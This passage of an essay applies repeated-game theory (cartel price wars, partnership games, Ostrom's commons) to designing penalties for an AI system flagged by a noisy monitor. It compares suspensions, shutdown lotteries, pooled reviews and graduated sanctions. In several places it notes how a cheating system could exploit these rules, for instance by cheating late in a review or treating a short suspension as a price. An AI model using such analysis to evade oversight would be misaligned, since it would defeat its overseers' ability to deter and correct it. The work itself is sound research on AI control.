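| 0 (full suspension) | 2 periods | 0.962 |
| 0.5 | 3 periods | 0.972 |
| 0.8 | 8 periods | 0.973 |
| 0.9 | 20 periods | 0.973 |

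In the example, restricting the system to half value for three periods is enough to deter cheating. A half-value restriction would have to last slightly more than four periods to deter as strongly as a two-period suspension.

The partial restrictions do a little better than full suspension because the overseer can adjust them more finely, whereas one period of suspension is too little and two are more than necessary. A well-behaved system's value depends only on the size of D, not on how the overseer divides it between severity and length, and in the example that value is at most 0.974. A restriction that removes less than about 4 per cent of the value of normal deployment fails to deter even when it is permanent.

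These figures apply only if a restricted system cannot gain by cheating. In Green and Porter's model, firms need no policing during a price war because each is already producing the amount that is most profitable for it. An AI system with reduced permissions may still gain by cheating. The restriction therefore has to remove the important opportunities to cheat, or the overseer has to review the system's work closely enough to catch any cheating that remains. The table does not include the staff time needed for close review.

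### Setting the trigger and the length together

Green and Porter showed that a trigger price and a punishment length could hold a cartel together, but they did not work out the best pair. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981, published in a journal in 1983), Porter chose both to maximise the cartel's expected profit. Under the best scheme, firms produce somewhat more than the output that would maximise their joint profit in any one period. Green and Porter explain that the cartel gives up some profit while cooperating because it then needs fewer and shorter price wars.

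The trade is worthwhile because, near the peak of joint profit, a small increase in agreed output barely lowers that profit but noticeably reduces what a firm can gain by cheating. Porter also found that the best total output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes noisier or the number of firms grows. With very many firms, it reaches the competitive level.

An overseer can make the same trade by removing temptations from normal deployment. Suppose that withholding one rarely needed permission lowered the value of honest work from 1 to 0.995 and cut the gain from cheating from 0.5 to 0.3. With the penalty set at the minimum that deters cheating, the loss from false alarms would fall from 0.026 to 0.3/19, or about 0.016. The system's value would rise from 0.974 to 0.979, despite the lost permission.

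Many monitors produce a score, and the overseer decides how high it must be to count as an alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.005 and the detection rate from 0.40 to 0.25. A two-period suspension would no longer deter cheating, but a three-period one would, and a well-behaved system would keep 0.986 of its value. The stricter threshold helps because an alarm would be 50 times as likely after cheating as after good behaviour, up from 20 times.

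Pushed far enough, this reasoning undermines the case for temporary punishment. Pearce's survey *Repeated Games*, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), reports that Porter often found permanent punishment best. A cartel can set its trigger so low that only an extraordinarily low price starts a price war, and then never end the war. In the running example, every alarm carries the same information, and permanent shutdown after a small, randomly chosen share of alarms would work as well as a short suspension.

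The overseer should also avoid reacting to very small pieces of evidence. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond to it quickly. Alarms are sudden events, so the theorem does not cover the oversight game. But some monitors give a suspicion score that drifts up and down, and over a few seconds the score may look much the same whether or not the system is cheating. An overseer who acted on every small movement would be relying on a likelihood ratio close to 1. Judging a longer stretch of the record avoids this problem but slows the response.

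### A principal who cannot promise permanence

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) explains why a punisher may choose temporary punishment, even though permanent punishment is often best in theory, by considering what the punisher can credibly promise. In the paper's model, a government (the principal) relies on a local authority (the agent) to prevent riots, attacks or tax evasion. The agent is better at this than the government but finds the effort burdensome. The government cannot see how hard the agent tries, so it cannot tell whether a large disturbance is due to negligence or bad luck.

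In each period the government either leaves the agent in charge or intervenes, doing the job itself and choosing how severe the intervention is. The least severe intervention is best suited to controlling disturbances directly. Anything harsher hurts both sides without preventing more disturbances at the time, so its only use is as punishment. Each added unit of severity hurts the agent less than the one before, but hurts the government by the same amount.

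A government that could commit in advance would make every intervention permanent. Instead of intervening temporarily after moderately large disturbances, it could intervene permanently after only the largest ones. It could set the cut-off so that both sides expect to do as well as before, as long as the agent tries hard. Very large disturbances are much more likely when the agent has been negligent, so the new rule punishes negligence more heavily. The government can then intervene even less often, which benefits both sides.

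Without the power to bind itself, the government would not go through with this. Once a harsh intervention has begun, the government would be better off dropping the extra severity, so it continues only if it can expect cooperation to return afterward, with the agent working hard again. Harsh interventions must therefore be temporary. In the long run, the two sides alternate between cooperation, which lasts until a disturbance exceeds a threshold, and intervention at a constant severity, which has a fixed probability of ending in each period.

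The harsher the intervention, the sooner cooperation has to resume for the government to be willing to carry it out. At low levels, more severity makes the whole punishment worse for the agent. Past a certain point the shorter duration outweighs the added harm, and the punishment as a whole becomes milder. The best severity i is the one at the turning point, where

A / h′(i) = (K + A i) / (h(i) − e).

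Here A is the government's loss per unit of severity, h(i) is the agent's loss in a period of intervention, and e is the agent's loss from working hard. K is the extra damage the government suffers from disturbances when it does the agent's job itself. The left side is how much the government loses by inflicting one more unit of loss on the agent through severity, and the right side is how much it loses by doing so through a longer intervention. The two are equal at the best severity.

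The model predicts that interventions become harsher, more frequent and shorter if hard work becomes more burdensome for the agent. If severity becomes less of a burden on the government, or disturbances more damaging to it, interventions become harsher and less frequent, but could become longer or shorter. Padró i Miquel and Yared compare these patterns with early imperial Rome's control of its client states, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. In these cases, interventions were temporary and repeated, and outside observers often judged them excessive.

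An AI overseer could make a punishment more severe by taking a flagged system off harmless work as well as risky work, but it would lose useful output and gain no immediate safety. A threat to do this for a year may therefore be less believable than a threat to do it for a week, and a system that doubts the longer threat will not respond to it. The oversight game avoids this difficulty by assuming that the overseer is committed to the rule. Under that assumption, permanent punishment does better in the model after the most informative alarms, so the case for temporary restriction is stronger when the overseer's commitment is weak.

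In the model, as the players become more patient, interventions become so rare that both sides receive almost the full value of cooperation. This result depends on the largest disturbances being almost conclusive evidence of negligence, so it does not carry over to the running example. There, no alarm is more than 20 times as likely after cheating as after good behaviour, and false alarms reduce payoffs by at least 0.026 however patient the players are.

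Padró i Miquel and Yared also consider a government that can replace the agent with an identical one. The government should rely only on replacement if its cost is below a certain threshold, and only on intervention if the cost is above it. An AI developer with another suitable model ready to deploy may therefore have little reason to suspend and restore the flagged one. The oversight game omits this possibility because it assigns a value of 0 to everything after a shutdown.

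### When a suspension becomes a price

If a system knows the size of a penalty, it can calculate whether cheating is worth it. Under the two-period rule, a system that can gain 0.8 by cheating will do so and accept the added risk of suspension. Critics might expect a patient system to be especially willing to cheat, since it can wait for the suspension to end.

In the oversight game, patience has the opposite effect, because the system earns something in every period of deployment and a patient system gives more weight to the periods it loses. A two-period suspension deters gains of up to about 0.63 at δ = 0.9, 0.72 at δ = 0.99 and 0.73 as δ approaches 1. The overseer can deter larger gains by choosing a longer term from the table, but a single fixed term has to be long enough to deter the largest gain the system might be offered. If the system occasionally had an opportunity worth 5, the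 suspension would need to last 20 periods, and a well-behaved system would then lose about 26 per cent of its value to false alarms.

The objection is much harder to answer if the system cares only about a single distant outcome. Such a system gains nothing from ordinary work, and a suspension only delays the outcome it wants. At δ = 0.99, a two-period delay lowers the value of its prospects by about 2 per cent. Since cheating raises the probability of an alarm by 0.38, it is worthwhile whenever it improves those prospects by more than about 0.75 per cent. Under shutdown at the first alarm, the improvement would have to exceed about 38 per cent. As δ approaches 1, the loss from any fixed delay approaches zero. Longer suspensions deter more, but a long enough suspension amounts to shutdown. A defender of temporary restriction therefore has to assume that the system values continued deployment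 for its own sake, or that its goal has a deadline.

### What a fixed term leaves out

A fixed-term restriction also treats every alarm alike, and once the term ends, the alarm has no further effect. If moral hazard is the only problem, ignoring past alarms loses no information, because when the rule works it deters misconduct and every alarm is false.

Suspension loses information if some systems are bad types that cheat whatever the penalty. Under the two-period rule, a bad system cheats for 2.5 periods on average, is suspended for two, and then cheats again, so over a long deployment it would cheat in about 56 per cent of all periods. Shutdown at the first alarm would end its cheating after an average of 2.5 periods. Suspension also leaves the risk of irreversible harm in place.

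The length of a suspension need not be fixed. Green and Porter used a single length for simplicity, but noted that firms could let it depend on how far the price had fallen below the trigger. An overseer could likewise suspend a system for longer when the monitor's score is higher. The suspension also gives staff time to examine the flagged episode for evidence that the alarm alone did not provide.

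The overseer could also run the simplified version of Capitaine and colleagues' cumulative test alongside the suspensions. Each alarm would bring a two-period suspension, and the overseer would withdraw the system permanently once the evidence reached the test's threshold. With the 1 per cent limit on wrongful withdrawals, a well-behaved system would still keep at least 0.95 of its value. A system that cheated constantly would be active for about 6.5 periods, interrupted by suspensions, before its withdrawal. Padró i Miquel and Yared expect a similar result in their own setting if agents differed in lasting ways that the government could not see. The government would eventually want to replace the agents it judged undesirable, and might use both interventions and replacement.

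## The case for all-or-nothing punishment applied rarely

In the running example, restrictions of any length and severity left a well-behaved system with at most about 0.974 of the value of uninterrupted deployment. The same limit applies to every deterrent rule that judges each period separately and uses penalties that hurt both sides. A rule that ignores nearly all alarms and responds to the rest with permanent shutdown reaches this limit exactly.

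### The least that deterrence can cost

In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1988; journal version 1991), Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce derived the ceiling for partners who see only a noisy sign of each other's effort. The same derivation works for the oversight game.

Let v be the highest value that honest deployment can have under any rule that deters cheating. The overseer cannot promise a future worth more than v, so it does best to promise v if there is no alarm and a lower value, v − D, if there is one.

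1. **The value recursion.** The system earns 1 today and then one of the two promised futures, so v = (1−δ) + δ[(1−p)v + p(v − D)]. Solving for v gives v = 1 − δpD/(1−δ).
2. **The binding constraint.** A larger D lowers v, so the overseer wants the smallest D that deters. At that point the gain from cheating exactly equals the added expected loss: (1−δ)g = δ(q − p)D. Rearranged, this is δD/(1−δ) = g/(q − p).
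3. **The substitution.** Putting the second result into the first gives v = 1 − pg/(q − p). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p leaves

v = 1 − g/(L−1).

With g = 0.5 and L = 20, the loss is 0.5/19, or about 0.026. In other games, the payoff from cooperation replaces the 1. In Wolitzky's partnership, for instance, each partner gets 2 from joint effort and gains 1 by shirking, so the best value is 2 − 1/(L−1).

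A more patient system can be deterred by losing a smaller share of its future, but that future is worth more, so the discount factor δ cancels out of the formula. In the example, the formula holds when δ is at least about 0.575, and the overseer can then reduce the loss only by improving the monitor or shrinking the temptation. At lower values of δ, even shutting the system down after every alarm fails to deter it.

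Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a similar limit on payoffs. Two partners choose how hard to work on a project that either succeeds or fails, and neither sees the other's effort. For one cost of effort in the range the paper covers, each partner expects about 0.27 without cooperation and could get 0.36 if both worked efficiently. No equilibrium gives the partners more than 0.30 on average, however patient they are. In the equilibrium that reaches 0.30, both work harder than is efficient, so that success is certain and any failure proves that someone shirked. Noisy monitoring still lowers their payoffs, because they have to overwork to eliminate false alarms.

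The cumulative test of Capitaine and colleagues preserves at least 0.99 of the value of honest deployment, which seems to exceed the ceiling, but it does so by deterring less. Under that test, a system with a long record of few alarms can cheat once at almost no risk, whereas the formula requires that no single act of cheating ever benefits the system.

The ceiling also applies only to rules based on the public record of alarms. *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, a later study of partnerships with two public signals, constructs an equilibrium in which players also take account of their own past actions, which nobody else saw. It shows that this equilibrium yields higher payoffs than the best symmetric one based on public signals alone.

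### A shutdown lottery

The overseer needs an alarm to cost the system D = 0.0133. One way to arrange this is to hold a public draw after each alarm, shut the system down permanently with probability φ, and otherwise carry on as if nothing had happened. The expected loss is then φv, so

φ = 0.0133/0.974 ≈ 0.0137.

Shutting a system down permanently after about 1.4 per cent of alarms is enough to deter cheating. Compared with shutdown after every alarm, this raises the average life of a well-behaved system from 50 periods to about 3,700 and the value of honest deployment from 0.336 to 0.974. Wolitzky calls this rule tolerant grim trigger and proves that no symmetric equilibrium of the partnership game gives a higher payoff.

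Suspending the system after every alarm can impose the same loss. The loss from a suspension of T periods is (1−δ^T)v, which equals φv when T is about 1.4. If suspensions must last a whole number of periods, the overseer can impose one period after 63 per cent of alarms and two after the rest. A ten-period suspension after one alarm in seven also works. All these rules have the same D, so they deter equally well and make a well-behaved system lose the same amount.

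In this model, permanence matters only through its effect on the expected loss per alarm. Shutdown at the first alarm is wasteful because it imposes about 25 times the loss that deterrence requires. An overseer who shut the system down after about one in 25 alarms would remove most of that waste. The share of alarms that need to end in shutdown is even smaller, because a system that expects to survive most alarms has more to lose.

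### Why two futures are enough

An overseer could use far more complicated rules, with penalties that depend on the whole history of alarms. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) found a way to study all such rules at once, by looking for the sets of payoffs that an equilibrium can produce without listing the rules themselves.

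Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short version of the method. Take any set W of possible values. A value v can come from W if there is an action for today, and a promised future value in W after each signal, that meet two conditions:

- Today's payoff and the expected promised value, weighted by (1−δ) and δ, add up to v.
- No player gains by choosing a different action today.

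The set W is self-generating if every value in it can come from W in this way. Every value in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium value. Each value comes with an action and a promised value for each possible signal. That promised value is also in the set, so it has its own action and promised values, and so on forever. No single departure is beneficial at any point, so by the one-shot deviation principle, no series of departures is beneficial either.

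The set has to be bounded because promises could otherwise be empty. Someone could deliver nothing today and promise v/δ tomorrow, then deliver nothing tomorrow and promise v/δ² the day after, and so on. Each promise would justify the one before it, even though nobody would ever receive anything.

The converse also holds. In an equilibrium, the play that follows any signal is itself an equilibrium, so the set of all equilibrium values is self-generating, and it is the largest such set.

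In the oversight game, the relevant set for honest deployment runs from 0 to 0.974. Keeping the system off today and promising 0 again gives 0. Honest deployment today, with a promise of 0.974 after silence and 0.960 after an alarm, gives 0.974. A lottery between the top and the bottom gives any value in between, and 0.960 is the lottery with a 1.4 per cent chance of shutdown. An overseer who did not know the top value could find it by starting with the range from 0 to 1 and repeatedly removing values that the remaining range cannot produce. The first round lowers the top from 1 to 0.9997, and later rounds bring it down towards 0.974.

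The overseer never needs an intermediate future, because replacing it with a lottery between extremes that has the same expected value changes nobody's payoff or incentives. This use of only the extremes explains the term bang-bang. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) had already shown this structure in cartels. In Green and Porter's model, it found a best symmetric equilibrium with only two output levels, where two sets of prices determine which one the firms produce next.

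Without a public lottery, the result depends on the signals. A monitor that either sounds an alarm or doesn't gives the overseer too few outcomes to imitate every lottery. A monitor with a continuous score gives enough because, as Wolitzky notes, small variations in the score can replace a random draw.

So far this shows only that the overseer can do as well using just the two extremes, no punishment and permanent shutdown. In the running example, every alarm carries the same evidence, and a 1.4-period suspension does exactly as well as the lottery. The extremes become necessary when some alarms are more incriminating than others.

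### Punishing only the strongest evidence

Suppose the monitor gives alarms of different strengths, and one kind occurs with probability q when a system cheats and p when it behaves well. Penalizing that kind of alarm deters cheating in proportion to q − p and harms a well-behaved system in proportion to p. The harm per unit of deterrence is therefore p/(q − p), or 1/(L − 1), where L = q/p is the alarm's likelihood ratio. The overseer should start by punishing only the kind with the highest L, and should punish weaker alarms only if certain shutdown after the strongest ones is not enough to deter cheating.

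For instance, divide the example's alarms into two kinds:

| | After good behaviour | After cheating | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 0.001 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Weak alarm | 0.019 | 0.30 | about 16 |
| Either | 0.020 | 0.40 | 20 |

If the overseer ignores weak alarms, the loss falls from 0.026 to 0.5/99, or about 0.005, and honest deployment is worth 0.995. Shutdown after about 5 per cent of strong alarms still deters cheating, even though the overseer disregards three quarters of the alarms that cheating sets off. If light penalties for weak alarms supplied half of the deterrence and heavier penalties for strong alarms supplied the other half, the value would be only about 0.981. Light penalties for weak alarms fall mostly on well-behaved systems and deter little.

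With a continuous score, the overseer can raise the threshold until certain shutdown above it is just enough to deter. If higher scores are always more incriminating, the best rule must then be bang-bang, with no penalty below the threshold and certain shutdown above it. Any penalty below the threshold would be better applied above it, where L is higher, and any penalty above it short of shutdown would leave some of the best evidence unused.

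The threshold cannot rise indefinitely. At δ = 0.99, a signal that appears in fewer than about 0.5 per cent of cheating periods cannot deter cheating on its own, because the expected loss would be too small even if the signal always led to shutdown. Very rare signals are also hard to calibrate, since an overseer would need thousands of periods of known good behaviour to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.001 from one of 0.002, and doubling the rate would double the losses from false alarms.

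The argument concerns how strong the evidence is for a single kind of offence. It doesn't justify punishing a trivial offence as heavily as a dangerous one, and an overseer who faces both still has to preserve marginal deterrence.

The best value also depends on whether the monitor's signal is evidence of cheating or of honesty. Suppose the monitor issued certificates of good behaviour instead of alarms, in 40 per cent of honest periods and 2 per cent of cheating ones. The overseer would have to punish the absence of a certificate, which occurs in 60 per cent of honest periods and 98 per cent of cheating ones. L would be only 1.63, and the best value would fall to about 0.21, although q − p would still be 0.38.

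Wolitzky's slides, following Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, examine what happens to cooperation as periods become very short. If the informative events are bad news, which shirking makes more frequent, each event remains equally strong evidence of shirking, and cooperation survives if the partners are patient enough. If they are good news, their absence over a very short period reveals almost nothing, and once periods are short enough, no symmetric equilibrium supports any cooperation. An overseer who reacts quickly should therefore look for signs of misconduct, and should judge the absence of good news, such as a missing certificate, only over longer stretches.

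### Judging several periods together

The ceiling of 1 − g/(L−1) assumes the system learns of each alarm before it next acts. An overseer who keeps the alarms secret and reviews several periods at once can exceed it.

An overseer could review two periods at a time, and be allowed to shut the system down only if both produced alarms. The probability of two alarms is p², or 0.0004, if the system behaves well, and pq, or 0.008, if it cheats in one period. The ratio is still 20, so the expected penalty needed to deter one act of cheating is still g/(L−1), but a well-behaved system bears it once per review instead of once per period. The same threat covers both periods because the system has no information about whether the other one has produced an alarm. Cheating in both is even less attractive, since it makes shutdown 400 times as likely as behaving well does.

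The same reasoning applies to a review of t periods that triggers punishment only if every period has an alarm. If the players are patient, the loss per period falls to about g/[t(L−1)], or 1/t of its former level.

The size of the penalty limits this saving. Alarms in every period of a review are so rare that each extra period multiplies the loss needed to deter by about 1/p, or 50. That loss is worth 1.3 periods of honest deployment for a one-period review, 67 for two periods, and about 3,400 for three. At δ = 0.99, the system's whole future is worth at most 100 periods, so a three-period review of this kind cannot deter. Deterrence would require δ of about 0.9997.

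A longer review can use a less demanding test, such as three alarms in 12 periods. In the table, the probability of shutdown after a failed review is the lowest that deters any single act of cheating.

| Periods per review | Failed review | Shutdowns after a failed review | Value of honest deployment | Average life of a system that always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An alarm | 1.4% | 0.974 | 183 periods |
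| 2 | Alarms in both periods | 68% | 0.987 | 18 periods |
| 12 | 3 or more alarms | 82% | 0.990 | 16 periods |
| 35 | 4 or more alarms | 74% | 0.991 | 47 periods |

Moving from one period to two halves the loss, but going from two to 35 removes only about a third of what remains. This is far less than the 1/t formula suggests, because these tests allow more false positives than a test that requires an alarm in every period.

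Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, explain that pooling makes monitoring more precise but also makes one act of cheating less likely to decide the outcome of a review, so the penalty has to be larger. They also show that the gain from withholding feedback can be large when penalties only destroy value, as they do in the oversight game, but is small for very patient players when penalties can transfer value from one player to another.

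Secrecy may be hard to maintain. Pausing the system or blocking a command would reveal the alarm to any system that can remember the interruption or read its own logs. A system that knew its record was quiet so far could then cheat late in the review, as under Capitaine and colleagues' block rule. Even if the alarms stay secret, a cheating system keeps running until the review ends.

### What the lottery takes for granted

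The lottery and the 1.4-period suspension are equivalent only if the system is risk-neutral. One act of cheating adds about a 1 in 190 chance of permanent shutdown. As Becker's analysis implies, that risk would deter a risk-averse system more than the suspensions do, but a system that enjoyed risk, or treated small probabilities as zero, would cheat. The system also has to trust the lottery, since an overseer could otherwise claim that every draw had resulted in shutdown, or that none had.

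The equivalence also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the overseer sets the shutdown probability at 1.4 per cent because it believes that δ is 0.99:

- If δ is really 0.98, the lottery deters gains only up to about 0.25, and the system cheats.
- If δ is really 0.999, the lottery deters far more than necessary, and the value of honest deployment falls to about 0.79.

A two-period suspension deters a gain of 0.5 in both cases and keeps about 96 per cent of the value. This is a substantial advantage because the overseer cannot directly observe how much weight a system gives to the future. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that must be robust to the discount factor. Its main result is that this requirement becomes more restrictive as monitoring gets worse. This is largely because strategies in which players randomise their actions become more important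 under noisy monitoring, and they are hard to sustain without a known discount factor. The shutdown lottery is a different case because it randomises the penalty instead of the action, but it depends on δ just as clearly.

The overseer must also know p and q. The lottery fails if the true detection rate is even slightly below 0.40. Doubling the share of alarms that lead to shutdown, to 2.8 per cent, would make the rule work for detection rates down to 0.21, but would lower the value of honest deployment to about 0.95. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) studies players who are uncertain about both payoffs and how signals relate to actions. It gives conditions under which patient players can still sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes. Those conditions require signals that carry enough information about what is unknown,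 which an overseer with only a few ambiguous alarms may not have.

The most serious omission is adverse selection. Under the single-period lottery, a bad system that doesn't respond to threats runs for 183 periods on average, compared with 2.5 under shutdown at the first alarm. Like a fixed suspension, the lottery makes no use of what repeated alarms reveal about the system's type. Pooled review reduces the problem, since the two-period version removes such a system after about 18 periods, but each review still takes no account of earlier ones.

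### Penalties that transfer value

All these calculations assume that a penalty hurts both sides. Without that assumption, the loss of g/(L−1) is no longer unavoidable.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that, under certain conditions, patient players can come as close as they like to full efficiency even with noisy signals. In a folk theorem, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them to can arise in equilibrium if players care enough about the future. Levin summarises the two conditions on the signals, which are that each player's different actions must produce different patterns of signals and that one player's misconduct must be distinguishable from another's.

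The second condition matters because it lets penalties move value between players, as in the partnership where each partner has a separate signal. With one common signal, a bad result counts equally against both partners. Making the first compensate the second would encourage the first to work but give the second a reason to shirk. Any punishment therefore has to fall on both partners, which destroys value. In Wolitzky's terms, two players with two actions each need at least three distinct signals to meet the condition, so a single good-or-bad result is not enough.

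The original proof had a gap in the step that builds these transfers between pairs of players. Songzi Du pointed it out, and an *Erratum* supplied a correct proof of the same lemma, so the theorem was unaffected.

Cartels face the same choice. Demougin and Fishman, in *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, modify Green and Porter's model so that the firms sell different products and can make side payments that add up to zero. Under a technical condition, some scheme of payments achieves the efficient outcome without price wars. Separate prices help because, unlike a single market price, they carry information about which firm broke the agreement.

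The oversight game is better placed than a partnership to reach an efficient outcome, because only one side's actions are hidden. Radner and colleagues explain that players whose actions are hidden need rewards after good signals as well as penalties after bad ones. If both partners' actions are hidden, the best outcome must leave room to reward both at once, which keeps it below the efficient level. If only one side's actions are hidden, the other side can supply the reward and collect the penalty.

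Suppose an alarm required the system to pay the overseer a fine worth 1.33 periods of honest deployment, one period later. The system would no longer gain by cheating. A well-behaved system would still lose about 0.026 per period on average, but the overseer would receive that amount and could return it as a fixed allowance that did not depend on alarms. False alarms would then cause no combined loss to the two sides.

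It is less clear what an AI system could give up as a penalty that the overseer could use. If training had led the system to value computing time for a particular project, the overseer could take some of that time and use it for something else. The overseer could also assign work that the system valued less and the overseer valued more. Neither penalty would help if the system wanted nothing that was useful to anyone else.

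Without money or something like it, the players must transfer value through their future conduct, and some loss remains at any δ below 1. Levin explains that if the best possible outcome could continue regardless of the signal, the signal would have no consequences, and a player tempted to cheat would do so. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that when players choose among a finite number of actions, the loss falls roughly in proportion to the square root of 1−δ, so moving from δ = 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts it about tenfold. They find that the same change cuts it about a hundredfold when the possible payoffs form a smooth curve, as in many games where players choose effort or output from a continuous range.

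Unlike shutdown, which hurts the overseer, transfers also give the overseer a reason to want false alarms. An overseer who collects a fine after every alarm would profit from an oversensitive monitor, so the system would depend on nobody having adjusted the monitor for that purpose.

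## The case for graduated sanctions

Under graduated sanctions, the response to an alarm depends on the system's record, whereas under the shutdown lottery the hundredth alarm has the same consequences as the first. Support for graduated sanctions comes from game theory, the economics of law and accident prevention, and field studies of villages that shared forests and canals for centuries.

### Punishing only a bad record

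Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed by Accident*, asks how society should respond when it can see that an offence happened but not whether the person meant it. For example, a taxpayer may forget to report some income, or a headlight may fail just after the driver has checked it. In the model, someone who tries to obey the law still commits an offence by accident with probability α in each period. If society deals with the person only once, it must either punish accidents or leave deliberate offences undeterred, but when they interact repeatedly, it can take the person's record into account.

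Rubinstein's rule punishes an act in period t+1 only if the share of earlier periods with such an act is greater than

α + √(2kα(1−α) ln ln t / t),

where k is any number above 1 and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a margin for bad luck, and it shrinks slowly as the record grows.

In the oversight game, alarms replace the act, and the false-alarm rate α is 0.02. The table uses k = 1.1, and its last column shows the number of periods in which a system could cheat before its expected alarm rate reached the limit.

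| Length of record | Expected false alarms | Alarms after which the next one brings punishment | Periods of cheating within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 periods | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| 10,000 periods | 200 | 231 | 81 |
| 100,000 periods | 2,000 | 2,103 | 270 |

The size of the margin comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random results can stray from their average. A well-behaved system's alarm rate fluctuates around 0.02, and the fluctuations shrink as the record grows. If k is above 1, the theorem guarantees that they exceed the margin only a finite number of times, so the overseer eventually stops wrongly punishing a well-behaved system. If k is below 1, they exceed the margin infinitely often.

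With no margin, the overseer would keep punishing a well-behaved system indefinitely. The system's alarm rate would be above 0.02 about half the time, so about half of its false alarms would lead to punishment.

A fixed margin has the opposite fault. Suppose the overseer always tolerated an alarm rate up to one percentage point above 0.02. A system that cheated in one period out of 76 would raise its rate by only half a point. Its record would eventually settle within the limit, and it could keep cheating at that pace without punishment. A shrinking margin eventually catches any constant rate of cheating. Rasmusen (2001) explains in notes on the paper that after 1,000 periods even a slightly high rate is strong evidence of deliberate offences. The margin can shrink more slowly than in Rubinstein's formula, as long as it goes to zero.

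Honest deployment keeps its full value under this rule, whereas the ceiling for rules that deter every act of cheating was 0.974. The difference comes from Rubinstein's assumption that both sides care only about their long-run average payoff, with no discounting. Neither a finite number of wrongful punishments nor a finite number of offences changes that average. The number of periods in which the system could cheat grows without limit, but as a share of the record it falls from 7 per cent to under 0.3 per cent (last column of the table), and a player who cares only about the average gains nothing from a vanishing share. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, however, the first 100 periods, when the rule is most lenient, carry 63 per cent of the total value.

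### Regular reviews

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, doubts that strategies designed for players who do not discount would work for players who do, and proposes a rule based on regular reviews instead. An employer pays a worker a constant wage for R periods, regardless of results, then counts the successes. If the agreed effort succeeds at rate a, the worker passes with at least Ra − B successes, where B is a margin for error. A worker who fails goes through a penalty phase of fixed length, in which both sides stop cooperating, and then starts a new review with a clean record.

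Radner lets the margin B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. Luck typically moves the total by an amount proportional to the square root of R, so in a long review the margin is large enough that an honest worker almost never fails. The margin is also a small share of a long review, so a worker who wants to pass cannot shirk much. Radner proves that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full efficiency. But at any fixed discount factor, the reviews cannot be arbitrarily long, and some loss remains.

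The worker in Radner's model has little reason to make an effort once the result of a review is certain. A worker who has already met the quota can safely shirk until the review ends, as under Capitaine and colleagues' block rule, and shirking can't worsen the result for one who has already failed. If an overseer reviewed 100 periods at a time and allowed five alarms, a system with its sixth alarm in period 40 could cheat for the remaining 60 periods without further penalty.

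Radner suggests paying the worker a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty phase longer the further the worker falls short. A penalty that grows with the shortfall is a graduated sanction, meant to leave a failing worker something to lose. Radner expects both changes to improve efficiency but does not know whether they lead to the best possible rule.

For patient players, reviews may not improve much on rules that respond to each signal as it arrives. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) study a principal who can keep performance signals private and judge them later. They find that keeping the signals private does not change the rate at which the efficiency loss shrinks as δ approaches 1, provided the signals can distinguish one party's misconduct from another's.

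### Small first fines

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as forests, canals and fisheries, which many people share and can ruin by overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that in communities that had managed such resources successfully for generations, people who broke the rules usually faced graduated sanctions, which depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

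The most detailed figures come from Castellón in eastern Spain, where farmers took turns drawing water from shared canals. Surviving books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. The rules allowed high fines, but guards and officials charged a few pennies at most, adjusting the amount to the gravity of the offence and probably to the farmer's means. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers had some 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, compared with about 200 recorded thefts, a recorded rate of 0.8 per cent. She notes that compliance would still be remarkable if the true rate were four times as high.

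Two thirds of the farmers fined in a year appeared in the book only once. Of the rest, 12 per cent appeared more than five times. If all 1,000 farmers had been equally likely to offend, almost nobody would have received more than five fines in a year. The town therefore probably had a few persistent offenders among many occasional ones, and the same penalty may not suit both groups.

The clearest evidence of escalation comes from Margaret McKean's research on three Japanese villages, which Ostrom describes. The villages closed their common lands for most of the year, and guards known as detectives patrolled them on horseback. Written codes set escalating penalties based on the offender's past behaviour. A detective who caught an occasional offender could demand some cash and sake. The village also seized the harvest, along with the tools and horses, which it returned for a fine. The fines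 ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence and how quickly the offender made amends. The last resorts were ostracism and banishment.

#### Reasons for starting low

Ostrom argues that most people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe that most others do. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to obey but know that offenders face coercion. Someone who usually obeys may still break the rule by mistake or in an emergency. A small fine reminds that person of the rule, but a large one may cause resentment and make them less likely to comply in future. The guard or neighbour who reports the offence may also want similar leniency some day. Repeated offences are a greater threat because they can convince everyone else that obeying is foolish, so Ostrom expects the community to punish them more heavily.

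She contrasts this with grim trigger and similar strategies, which she had not seen anyone use in any of her cases. During the depression of the 1930s, for example, almost everyone in one of McKean's villages broke the rules of the commons. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised with the offenders and expected the trouble to pass, and the commons survived.

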